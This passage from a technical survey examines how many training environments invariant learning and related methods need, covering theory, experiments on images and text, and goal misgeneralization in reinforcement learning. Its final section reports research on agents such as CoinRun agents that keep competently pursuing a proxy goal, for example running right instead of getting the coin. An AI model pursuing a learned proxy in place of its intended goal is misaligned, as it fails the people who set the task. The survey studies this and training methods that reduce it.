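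In *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) prove a guarantee for a two-step method. They assume that the inputs are a nonlinear function of a few hidden features, and that these features and the target follow a linear causal model. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses inputs and reconstructs them, learns the features from the training environments. DRIG then fits a linear predictor to the learned features. These don't have to match the true features exactly, because a linear predictor can undo any rescaling, mixing or constant offset. Sola and colleagues say this is, to their knowledge, the first guarantee of its kind for nonlinear problems.

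The guarantee covers bounded shifts of the hidden features, which can produce complicated changes in the raw inputs. It requires the learned features to be a linear transformation of the true ones, plus a constant, everywhere a future environment can reach. The ball predictor of Rosenfeld and colleagues violates this requirement because its features change form outside the training region. Sola and colleagues cite theorems under which the training distribution determines the features up to such a transformation. With finite data, however, an autoencoder can be accurate on every training example and still be wrong in regions with no training examples, where a strong shift is likely to move inputs.

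## How many environments are needed if they are drawn at random?

The linear thresholds for IRM concern arbitrary test environments, and anchor regression covers every shift up to a chosen strength. A hospital chain may need a weaker guarantee than either. If its training hospitals are a random sample of all its hospitals, a predictor only has to work in most of the others, and its performance in hospitals unlike any in the chain doesn't matter.

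Dwork and colleagues ask how many environments this version of the problem takes. A fixed probability distribution, which we can call the source, produces environments at random. The learner gets data from $E$ of them and picks a classifier $f$ from a given set. With $R^e(f)$ for the error rate in environment $e$, the aim is

$$\Pr_{e}\big[R^e(f) > \tau\big] \le \gamma$$

so the error may exceed the threshold $\tau$ in at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the environments that the source produces. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the one in anchor regression.) The learner may miss this aim with probability $\delta$, in case the training sample is unlucky. The only assumption is that some classifier in the set has an error of at most $\tau - \alpha$ in every environment. With $\tau = 30\%$, $\alpha = 10$ percentage points and $\gamma = 5\%$, some classifier errs in at most 20% of cases at every hospital,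 and the learner has to find one that errs in at most 30% of cases at 95% of hospitals.

The aim does not require invariant features, so a classifier may use the background as long as its error stays below $\tau$. In the earlier example, the ball predictor failed only in new environments that reversed the part shared by all the training environments. If the source never reverses that part, the ball predictor easily meets the aim.

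### The domain shattering dimension

The VC dimension is a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. It is the largest number of data points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Dwork and colleagues define a similar measure with environments in place of data points. A set of environments is shattered if, however we divide it into two groups, some classifier has an error below $\tau - \alpha$ in every environment in the first group and above $\tau$ in every environment in the second. The domain shattering dimension, written $g$ here, is the size of the largest shattered set.

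Four classifiers are enough to shatter two hospitals at $\tau = 30\%$ and $\alpha = 10$ points:

| Classifier | Error at hospital A | Error at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | 40% | 40% |

A good result at hospital A doesn't show whether a classifier works at hospital B, because classifiers 1 and 2 do equally well at A and only data from B can separate them. If the set contained only classifiers 1 and 4, data from either hospital would be enough to identify the one that works at both, and $g$ would be 1.

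Errors between 20% and 30% count for neither group, so small differences between hospitals don't raise the dimension. The threshold is also the same in every environment. The older fat-shattering dimension lets the threshold vary between environments, and it can be large even if every classifier's error is below $\tau$ in every environment and there is nothing to learn.

### Upper and lower bounds

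The training rule that Dwork and colleagues analyze is a min-max version of ERM. It picks the classifier whose highest error in any training environment is lowest. If the learner can estimate the errors accurately enough, the fraction of environments where this classifier exceeds $\tau$ is at most of order

$$\frac{g\,\log^2 E + \log(1/\delta)}{E}$$

The required number of environments therefore grows roughly as $g/\gamma$, apart from logarithmic factors.

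A classifier that fails in more than 5% of environments has less than a 0.6% chance of passing in 100 random ones. With many candidates, though, at least one bad classifier may pass by luck, so the sample has to be large enough to make that unlikely. For a million candidates, with $\gamma$ and $\delta$ both at 5% and unlimited data, 328 environments are enough, because $0.95^{328}$ times a million is just under 0.05. The number of spurious dimensions doesn't enter this calculation. For infinite sets of classifiers, Dwork and colleagues use $g$ to limit how many different patterns of success and failure the classifiers can produce on $2E$ environments. They then sum the probability of a lucky pass over patterns instead of classifiers.

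As in Example 1, minimizing the largest training error does not necessarily remove spurious features. The guarantee is only that the features the chosen predictor relies on will keep working in nearly all environments drawn from the same source.

Ordinary ERM has no such guarantee. Dwork and colleagues give an example with two classifiers. The first has 30% error in every environment, and the second has no error in half of the environments and 50% error in the rest. With many training environments, ERM picks the second because its average error is lower, at 25%, even though it exceeds a 30% error threshold in half of the environments. The min-max rule picks the first once the training sample includes an environment where the second has 50% error, which has a 97% probability of happening within five draws.

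The lower bound nearly matches the upper one. In the proof, the source usually produces an environment where every classifier in the set is right. With probability $4\gamma$ it instead produces one of $g$ rare environments. Each of these has two possible versions, and a classifier that does well in one version does badly in the other. The learner has to guess the version of any rare environment missing from its sample, and it guesses wrong about half the time. It therefore needs at least $g/(16\gamma)$ environments, which is 125 for $g = 100$ and $\gamma = 5\%$.

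This bound applies to a slightly harder task, in which the learner has to keep its error below about 22% when $\tau = 30\%$ and $\alpha = 10$ points. The proof also adds the constructed environments to the original family. Without some such addition, the bound would be false for certain families. For instance, if no two environments share any inputs, a learner who knows the family can write down a classifier that is best in all of them without seeing any data.

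### From the VC dimension to a number of environments

Computing $g$ is generally difficult, but Dwork and colleagues bound it by the VC dimension $d_{\text{VC}}$ of the set of classifiers:

$$g \le O\big(d_{\text{VC}}\,\log(1/\alpha)\big)$$

They also show that some sets of classifiers reach this bound. Their example is a set of classifiers that answer "yes" above a cut-off on a line, which has a VC dimension of 1. In each environment the correct labels alternate along the line, so as the cut-off moves, the error alternates between just under and just over 30%. The labels switch in different places in different environments. Ten environments can be shattered this way, but only with $\alpha$ below 1/4,100, so the extra factor matters mainly when the learner has to account for tiny differences in error.

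Linear classifiers on $n$ inputs have a VC dimension of $n + 1$, so for 110 inputs the bound on $g$ is of order $111 \log(1/\alpha)$. The number of environments guaranteed to be enough again grows linearly with the dimension, which here includes the invariant inputs as well as the spurious ones. This is only an upper bound, and $g$ may be far smaller for a particular family of environments.

$g$ is small when the environments resemble one another. Two environments are close if every classifier with an error of at most $\tau$ in one of them has an error in the other that differs by at most $\alpha/2$. Dwork and colleagues prove that $g \le N$ if every environment is close to one of $N$ prototypes. With a single prototype, one training environment is enough.

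Suppose a simulator has one setting that runs from 0 to 100, and moving it by one unit changes no classifier's error by more than one percentage point. With $\alpha = 10$ points, the ten values 5, 15, ..., 95 can serve as prototypes, so $g$ is at most 10 even if the inputs are images with a million pixels. With two such settings, a grid of 400 prototypes is enough. The grid grows exponentially with the number of settings, so the VC bound soon becomes the lower of the two bounds.

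The margin $\alpha$ is necessary for these results. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, study predictors that return a set of labels, such as all the diagnoses that remain plausible. A predictor succeeds in an environment if, for every label, its sets include that label in a required share of the cases that have it. Without a margin between success and failure, linear predictors with two or more inputs can shatter any number of environments. No finite number of training environments therefore makes success in them a reliable guide to success in new ones for every predictor and every source.

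Tsibulsky and colleagues get a finite number by restricting the environments. They assume that the inputs for each label are Gaussian, and that the covariance for a label can differ between environments only by a scale factor. The number of environments in their theorem is proportional to the number of inputs, apart from a term for the allowed probability of failure. It also grows with the inverse square of the tolerated fraction of bad environments, so halving that fraction quadruples the number of environments.

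### Rare and missing environments

The guarantee puts no limit on the error in the tolerated fraction of environments. At $\gamma = 5\%$, a classifier that is always wrong in one hospital out of 25 is acceptable. If the source reverses a spurious correlation in 1% of environments, covering those environments requires setting $\gamma$ below 1%, which multiplies the number of training environments needed by more than five. A better training rule cannot avoid this, since it takes 299 random draws to have a 95% chance of including even one such environment.

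Results that assume randomly drawn environments do not cover environments that the source never produces. This is a serious restriction for the problem that motivated the work, carrying medical knowledge from large research hospitals to remote communities. Training data usually come from well-funded hospitals, and a rural clinic is not a random draw from among them.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, drop the assumption that environments are drawn at random and allow any training environments and any new one. An absolute guarantee is then impossible, because the training environments could all be identical and differ completely from the new one. The paper instead compares the learner with all the classifiers in a given set whose error is at most some threshold in every training environment. In a new environment, the learner's error must not exceed that of the worst of these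 classifiers by more than a small allowance.

The guarantee is strong if training has eliminated every classifier that fails in the new environment. But if even one classifier that relies on the background has passed every training environment, the guarantee allows an error as high as that classifier's when the background correlation reverses. More environments help only by eliminating such classifiers.

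### Environments that arrive one after another

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, also do without a random source, but they let the learner retrain after each new environment. In round $t$ the learner commits to a predictor $\hat\beta_t$, an opponent chooses the next environment, and the learner incurs the expected loss there, $f_t(\hat\beta_t)$. After $T$ rounds its regret is

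$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\hat\beta_t) \;-\; \min_{\beta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\beta)$$

The second term is the total loss of the best single predictor chosen in hindsight. The opponent can only combine a fixed set of base environments, and the loss in each is strongly convex (bowl-shaped).

In the version called interpolation, the opponent mixes the base environments in any proportions, such as 70% of one hospital's patients and 30% of another's. The lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee grows as $\log T$, and ERM on all the environments seen so far achieves this rate. After $t$ environments, one more adds regret of order $1/t$, so the hundredth adds about a tenth as much as the tenth. This decline is steady, with no threshold at which the problem is solved. The lower bound depends on how far apart the base environments are, not directly on how many there are.

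Extrapolation allows slightly negative weights, such as 1.1 times the loss in one environment minus 0.1 times the loss in another. Subtracting a convex (bowl-shaped) loss can leave a non-convex one, which makes the game much harder. If the opponent can react to the learner's choices, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks. If the opponent must fix the sequence in advance, the regret is still at least of order $\sqrt{T}$. A noisy version of ERM attains that rate if it can solve a non-convex optimization problem in each round, but no fast algorithm can guarantee shrinking average regret unless P = NP. Ignoring constants, the average regret after 10,000 environments would be about 0.001 for interpolation and 0.01 for extrapolation.

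ERM is optimal in this game but fails in the earlier example with two classifiers because the goals differ. Regret depends on total loss over all rounds, so a predictor with 25% error on average beats one with a constant 30%, even if it does very badly half the time. An invariant predictor is the right benchmark in the game only if it has the lowest total loss over the environments that came up.

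### More environments or more data from each?

*On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) bounds the average error in new environments by the training error plus several other terms, including terms for sampling error that shrink as the number of environments and the number of examples in each increase. The bound has one more term for the model's flexibility than a bound for learning from a single distribution, because the model can overfit to the training environments as well as to the examples in them. According to the paper, the best model for new environments is therefore likely to be simpler than the best model for new data from the training environments.

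The min-max rule needs accurate error estimates for every classifier in every training environment. Each environment must supply a number of examples roughly proportional to $d_{\text{VC}}$, so the total is roughly proportional to $E \times d_{\text{VC}}$. Dwork and colleagues show in *Rural Readiness* that, in the worst case, a learner that must meet the threshold in every training environment can't use far fewer examples. Their proof uses classifiers that each fail in only one environment. Only data from that environment can reveal the failure, so the learner needs data from every environment.

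The learner needs far fewer labelled examples if it may accept classifiers that fail in a small fraction $\rho$ of the training environments. It can then collect data from a random subset of them, and the factor $E$ in the total number of examples becomes $1/\rho$, apart from logarithmic factors. With 1,000 environments and $\rho = 1\%$, it needs about a tenth as many examples. When the environments are drawn at random, the total is of order $d_{\text{VC}}$ if the other parameters are held constant. The number of environments must still grow with $g$, and the fraction of new environments in which the classifier fails can rise by $\rho$.

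*Rural Readiness* proves that, up to constant factors, labelled cases from the new environment do not reduce the worst-case data requirement either, until there are nearly enough of them to learn from on their own. For a rural clinic with only a handful of labelled patients, the research hospitals would still need about as much data as before.

Zheng claims a more direct trade, in the data requirement for ERM mentioned at the start of the report:

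$$N \ge \frac{\chi}{2\epsilon^2 E} + \frac{\kappa\, d_{\text{VC}}}{\epsilon\, m}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples per environment, and $\epsilon$ is the average excess training loss over the best classifier for each environment. The number $m$ measures how clear-cut the labels are, and $\chi$ and $\kappa$ are treated as constants. The first term shrinks in proportion to $1/E$, and the second is the floor.

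The proof wrongly assumes that one classifier trained on the pooled data has an average training loss no higher than that of separate classifiers trained on each environment. In fact, the separate classifiers have the average loss that is no higher, because each minimizes the loss in its own environment. If the label is always "yes" in one environment and always "no" in another, any single classifier has an average error of one half. The claimed bound goes to zero as $N$ grows, so the theorem is false as stated.

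The formula also omits a positive term, so the sample size it gives doesn't bring even the claimed bound down to $\epsilon$. With the constants from Zheng's illustration, ten environments and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 143 examples per environment, but the bound at that sample size is still about 0.115. Zheng reports no experiments, so the $1/E$ trade-off remains a conjecture.

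## Do experiments agree with the theoretical counts?

Simulations mostly agree with the counts. When the spurious features change independently of one another, IRM fails until there are more environments than spurious dimensions. When a single shortcut varies in strength, two environments have been enough, even for images and text. Results on natural data are harder to interpret because nobody knows the number of spurious dimensions.

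### Simulations with a known number of spurious dimensions

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their threshold on data from their linear Gaussian model, with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features and 99.8% using the spurious ones, as long as the training correlations held. The researchers trained IRM five times, with different environments each time, and tested it on new environments with the spurious means reversed.

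With up to six environments, IRM performed about as well as ERM and failed badly after the reversal. With more than six, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. This agrees with a threshold near $d_s$, but it doesn't settle whether the exact requirement is $d_s + 1$ or the corrected $d_s + 2$, because with seven environments the outcome depends on the means and variances. IRM also occasionally found the invariant solution with exactly six environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the misleading solution is then a single point, which the optimizer can easily miss.

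Training was unstable, and IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight $\lambda$ and the learning rate were carefully tuned. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore looked for one setting that worked reasonably well in all five runs. The simulation shows that IRM can succeed when the number of environments is above the threshold, but a poor setting could still produce the ERM predictor.

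Chen and colleagues ran a larger simulation with three invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, and gave each environment its own random covariance matrix. They used between 3 and 15 environments with 1,000 examples each, so IRM always had far fewer environments than its threshold. Iterative feature matching, their method that discards spurious dimensions in rounds, had the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments. CORAL, which matches features in a single step, also did much better than ERM and IRM.

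By the earlier count of equations and unknowns, 15 environments could be enough here. Three rounds with five new environments each would leave at most 10, then 2, then 0 spurious dimensions, while a single round with all 15 could leave 3. In the experiment, however, using new environments in each round did slightly worse than reusing all of them every time. The results support matching in rounds, but they don't show that each round needs the new environments that the proof assumes.

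Their second test added a row of 28 noise pixels to images of handwritten digits. In training, the covariance of the noise given the label differed between 12 environments, and at test the noise was unrelated to the label. Feature matching again beat ERM and IRM. Matching at several layers helped further, but only if the layers became narrower, and three layers of equal width brought no significant gain. Because the number of environments stayed at 12, this test doesn't measure how many each method needs.

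Researchers have also tested ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov, the methods that compare class averages and covariances, on synthetic problems called Linear Unit-Tests. These had five invariant and five spurious dimensions, two to ten environments, and 10,000 examples per environment. In the problem closest to the Gaussian model, ISR-Mean matched the optimal invariant predictor once there were six environments, as the theory predicts. IRM needed more than six. The spurious variances were equal in that problem, so six environments should also have been enough for the IRM objective. IRM probably needed more because it is hard to train. In a version with unequal variances, ISR-Cov needed only two environments.

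### Failures with other causes

A method can also fail because the wrong predictor minimizes its objective. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) analyzes a regression problem with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two environments. As in the two-bit problem, the ellipses that the IRMv1 condition produces also cross at predictors that use the spurious feature. One of these has a lower training loss than the correct predictor, so even a perfect optimizer would return a wrong predictor.

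Huh and Baidya also explain part of the instability. A penalty enforces a constraint exactly only as its weight grows without limit, and a very large weight makes training slow and unstable. They instead use the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a term that accumulates the remaining violations during training. This method works with a moderate penalty weight and needs little tuning.

They propose replacing the IRMv1 condition with MRI-v1, which requires the average product of prediction and target to be equal in all environments. For a linear predictor this is a linear equation in the weights, so there are no extra crossing points. They prove that $d_s + 1$ environments then remove every spurious dimension if the spurious features' average products with the target vary in enough independent ways. They also report much better results than IRMv1 on image problems. But the new condition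 can exclude invariant features. In Example 1, the average product of $X_1$ and $Y$ is $\sigma^2$, which differs between the environments, and the best predictor that satisfies the condition is zero.

Large networks can also overfit, which erased IRM's advantage over ERM in simulations by Wald and colleagues. Sparse IRM, a 2022 variant, is meant to limit overfitting by keeping only some of a network's weights active, which leaves less capacity to satisfy the penalty by fitting every example. Adding environments would not address this problem unless the extra data also made a perfect fit harder.

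### Why two environments were enough for Colored MNIST

The best-known success of IRM used only two training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits red or green and trained a network to tell low digits from high ones. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, so digit shape predicted the label 75% of the time. The colour did not match the label with probability 0.2 in one training environment and 0.1 in the other, but with probability 0.9 at test. ERM relied on colour and reached 17.1% accuracy at test. IRM reached 66.9%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images.

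This does not contradict the linear threshold, even though colour affects hundreds of pixels, because all those pixels change together. The Gaussian model shows why this matters. Suppose there are 100 spurious dimensions with equal variances, and the spurious means are $m$ in one environment and $2m$ in the other. A weighted sum with weights $p$ has the same optimal coefficient in both environments only if

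$$p^\top m = 2\,p^\top m$$

which means that $p^\top m = 0$. Any sum that passes is then uninformative in training, and the classifier gives it no weight. Two environments therefore remove the influence of all 100 dimensions. The theorem that IRM fails when $E \le d_s$ doesn't apply, because it requires the spurious means to be linearly independent. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' simulation they were independent, since each mean was a separate random draw.

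The experiment also favoured IRM in other ways. The training data identified each image's environment, and the 25% label noise was high enough to avoid the failure in the two-bit problem, which occurs only when the invariant bit is highly reliable. The penalty also needed tuning. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite a finding from work on risk extrapolation that $\lambda$ has to change to specific values at precisely the right time in training.

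Tests of the ISR methods on photographs of birds also used two environments, one with water in the background and one with land. The task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. An ordinarily trained network classified 62.9% of pictures correctly in its worst combination of bird and background. Replacing only the network's last layer raised this to 76.1% with ISR-Mean and 82.5% with ISR-Cov. With two environments, ISR-Mean can remove only one difference between class averages. Removing it still helped because the background defined the environments, so the difference pointed largely towards the background.

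### The DomainBed comparison

Natural environments are rarely so convenient. In 2021 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, published DomainBed, a benchmark that compares methods under the same tuning rules. Chen and colleagues summarize this and a related study as showing that, in fair comparisons, IRM and similar methods do not consistently outperform ERM on either realistic data or simple linear problems.

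The small number of environments could explain this. Several DomainBed datasets have four domains, such as photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, so a model trains on three and is tested on the fourth. If the styles differ in independent ways, three environments are far too few for a linear method. But the benchmark can't confirm this explanation, because poor training or tuning would produce the same result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz emphasized tuning and argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

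### Text shortcuts with two environments

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at when IRM helps by testing it on text classification with two training environments. They used a fixed pretrained language model, DistilBERT, to turn each text into 768 numbers, then trained a linear classifier on those numbers, once with ERM and once with IRMv1.

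They created shortcuts in three ways:

- **Label-generated:** they inserted a word tied to the label, which agreed with it 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- **Confounding:** a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word, and the word misreported that variable 1% or 10% of the time.
- **Selection:** they kept examples so that a feature of the text matched the label in 70% or 90% of them.

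At test they reversed the shortcut completely. The table gives the test accuracy in percent, first for ERM and then for IRM.

| Origin of the shortcut | Usefulness of book reviews | Topic of news articles | Genre of films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 and 67.2 | 41.7 and 79.8 | 14.7 and 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 and 63.8 | 24.4 and 69.9 | 62.2 and 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 and 72.1 | 75.6 and 83.6 | 20.9 and 70.1 |

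IRM did better in all nine cases. As with colour, two environments were enough because they differed in the strength of one shortcut, and the test changed that same shortcut. The experiment doesn't show what IRM would do with a second shortcut that was equally strong in both environments. Overfitting was also unlikely, since the book review task had 80,000 training examples for a classifier with 768 inputs. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that IRM may behave differently when the whole language model is trained.

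The size of the difference in the shortcut's reliability between the two environments also mattered. When the shortcut was equally reliable in both, IRM did no better than ERM. A small difference often brought some improvement, and accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. Limited data or a fixed penalty weight $\lambda$ can explain this. Near the ERM solution, the penalty for using the shortcut grows roughly with the square of the difference. When the difference is small, two environments that are sufficient in theory can therefore have little effect in practice unless $\lambda$ increases to compensate.

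Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult because using the shortcut improves accuracy on the usual validation data. On new examples from the training distribution, ERM was more accurate than IRM in all nine cases, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. A researcher who used such data to choose between the two would have picked ERM every time, even though IRM was better after the reversal. Adding more environments with the same shortcut would not fix this model selection problem.

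Grunenwald and colleagues then used the naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in online biographies. They chose ten pairs of professions and resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of one environment and 80% of the other. When the correlation was reversed at test time, average accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. IRM improved on ERM for every pair, and the gain was larger for professions with similar biographies, where models are more likely to rely on gender. But for attorneys and paralegals, IRM reached only 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing.

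Their last test added actors' names to film reviews as clues to whether a review was positive. The names appeared in 5% of reviews and matched the label 100% of the time in one environment and 85% in the other. When the name was misleading, ERM's accuracy was 57.4% and that of IRM with $\lambda = 100$ was 67.1%. On the original reviews, ERM's accuracy was 75.9% and IRM's was 71.6%. With $\lambda = 10$, IRM had slightly better overall test accuracy than ERM, but removed much less of the reliance on names than with $\lambda = 100$. The best $\lambda$ therefore depends on how often misleading names will occur, which can't be determined from the training data.

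In all these tests, the researchers had built the environments to expose a known shortcut. Earlier studies that Grunenwald and colleagues review suggest that this design choice matters a great deal. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, but it did better when researchers made the environments differ in how common a known bias was. IRM also showed no consistent advantage over ordinary training on WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts.

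### Varying the training domains

Recent studies with modern networks have varied the training domains directly. They show whether more domains help in practice, but most don't test the theoretical counts because they use ordinary training instead of an invariance method.

*Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) trained a model on one, two or three releases of a collection of image datasets, leaving out one domain at a time for testing. Accuracy on the missing domain rose as releases were added, but only modestly for domains that depend on simple visual features. The paper conjectures that these domains benefit more from extra images per class than from extra variety. Each release added images and classes as well as variety, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

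*REVELIO* (2025) separated the effect of more settings from the effect of more data. It estimates how demanding a task is for a person from body signals and eye tracking, in settings that include driving and two video games. The researchers trained on several settings and tested on one left out, then reduced the training data to the size of a single setting. With the amount of data held equal, training on more settings did not improve results in general, but it protected against the risk of training on a single setting that transferred badly. Apart from that protection, the average gain was only 0.02 to 0.03 on the performance score, and 2 of 12 comparisons were significant. More data from the same settings had no consistent effect either.

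The choice of training domains may explain some of these differences. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) studied CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions. Training on a wide range of visual styles clearly improved performance on a style left out of training. But when the researchers added styles one at a time, some helped a lot and others helped little or made performance slightly worse. The researchers concluded that the relation between the added domains and the test domain is critical. Similarly, in the linear theory, an added environment helps only if it changes a spurious feature in a way that the earlier environments did not.

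## What do the counts say about ruling out proxy objectives?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding its actions. Like a classifier, the agent can rely on a spurious feature, and it may then pursue the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a proxy for the goal that its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this.

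An agent that gets stuck or moves at random in the new setting has lost its competence, which is a different failure from goal misgeneralization. Developers can also reward the wrong thing, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls goal misspecification. Goal misgeneralization can happen even if the reward is exactly right.

Langosco and colleagues make "competent" precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. The agent may be heading for some goal, or it may be following a simple rule for reacting to the square in front of it. They call low-reward behavior goal misgeneralization if the goal explanation fits better. In constructed examples on a 20-by-20 grid, paths to the goal's old position were millions of times more likely under the goal explanation, while mostly random paths fitted the simple rule better.

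### CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still crossed the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

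Running right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward favoured neither goal. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, misgeneralization became much rarer, and more randomization reduced it further. Even agents trained without randomly placed coins missed the coin less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they had not learned to ignore it completely.

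*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and then spread the training coins over the rightmost 20% of each level. The resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the level. An agent in a maze game needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed cheese in a region at the upper right corner and enlarged the region step by step, but the agent kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

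### Translating features into goals

The table translates the terms of invariance-based learning into terms for a learned goal.

| In prediction | For a learned goal | In CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | One distribution over levels | Levels with the coin at the right end |
| Target | The reward | 10 points for the coin |
| Invariant feature | A feature with the same relation to the reward in every environment | Touching the coin |
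| Spurious feature | A feature whose relation to the reward can change | Reaching the right end |
| Predictor that uses a spurious feature | A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that pursues a proxy | Running right |

The 100,000 training levels count as one environment because they come from one distribution. Treating each level as a separate environment would not help rule out the proxy objective, because the coin is at the right end in all of them.

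The 2% result is consistent with the linear theorem, even though a mixture of fixed and random coins is still a single environment, because touching the coin completely determines the reward. Suppose a learner predicts the reward as $w_1$ for touching the coin plus $w_2$ for reaching the right end. As long as the coin is always at the end, any two weights that add up to 10 predict the reward perfectly. Once some episodes include one event without the other, only $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0$ predict it perfectly.

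This is the fully informative case from earlier, in which regression on pooled data needs no minimum number of environments. With 100 spurious features, the episodes would have to separate them in 100 independent ways, but one distribution over levels could supply all those episodes. The linear threshold for IRM comes from a model in which the invariant features predict the target imperfectly. A game in which the agent can't always see the coin would match that model more closely, because knowing the coin's usual position would help.

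### Where the translation is strained

An agent's actions affect later rewards as well as the current one, so the features to keep include causes of future rewards. In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward. But Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) point out in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* that predicting the return, which is the total reward over time, also requires the velocities.

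Some features are hard to classify as invariant or spurious because they are useful steps towards the goal. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which required a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A key does help to open a chest, whereas a green background does not make an animal a cow, and only the value of an extra key changed between the two sets of levels.

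The theory also assumes unlimited data from every environment, but an agent sees only the data its actions lead to. An agent that runs past a coin doesn't receive the reward that would correct it, so adding levels with moved coins helps only if the agent sometimes reaches the coins. Each change to the policy changes the distribution of the training data.

It can even be unclear what goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agents had a policy, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the right end passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agents ran through it all 114 times they reached it. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to move right.

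A spurious feature can also influence a single choice without giving the agent a wrong goal. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents learned to answer factual questions, typically with web search, and mathematics questions with a code interpreter. The factual questions had a formatting cue during training. When the researchers added the cue to a mathematics question, the agent called the search tool.

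### Training against the worst level

Developers can't simply add a few levels that expose a proxy if they don't know what it is. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a training method that searches for such levels. In the paper, a level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy gets a return on the true goal that is more than $C$ below the best possible. A share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing.

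Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, one of these policies is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short on the true goal. For example, if 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, a policy can fail completely in all of them and still be within 0.01 of the best average. The theorem shows only that training could produce such a policy.

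The alternative is to minimize regret, which is the gap between a policy's return in a level and the best possible return there. An adversary chooses the distribution of levels that maximizes the policy's expected regret, and training minimizes that maximum:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\Big]$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, and $\Lambda$ is a distribution over levels. The second theorem shows that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected return under every distribution of levels. Because the policy observes which level it is in, a single policy can be optimal in all of them, so the minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of zero has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level.

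This guarantee requires no minimum number of environments and also applies to nonlinear policies. This works because the adversary can choose any level that can occur, which leaves no level outside training where a policy could behave differently. The guarantee therefore holds only if the developers can train on every kind of level that will occur in deployment, the reward is correct in all of them, and the adversary finds the levels with high regret.

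Using regret instead of return matters when some levels are unsolvable. Every policy gets the same low return in an unsolvable level, so maximizing the worst-case return doesn't reward the agent for improving on other levels. Regret in an unsolvable level is zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret selects other levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied $\alpha$, the share of distinguishing levels in training, from 0.001% to 10% in three mazes. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first maze and on a dish in the second, and the third had keys and chests. In the corner and key mazes, agents trained the ordinary way pursued the proxy until $\alpha$ reached about 10%. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

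The regret-based methods kept a store of levels with high estimated regret and trained on those more often. In the corner maze, all of them generalized correctly when 1% of the training levels were distinguishing levels. The strongest combination also made random edits to stored levels and used a program that calculated the best possible return for each level. It worked well in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

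Such a program is rarely available outside simple games. A more practical estimate of the best return is the highest return the agent has achieved so far in that level. With this estimate, the same editing method did worse than ordinary training in the key maze. The agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance in that maze's distinguishing levels, so the estimated regret was misleading.

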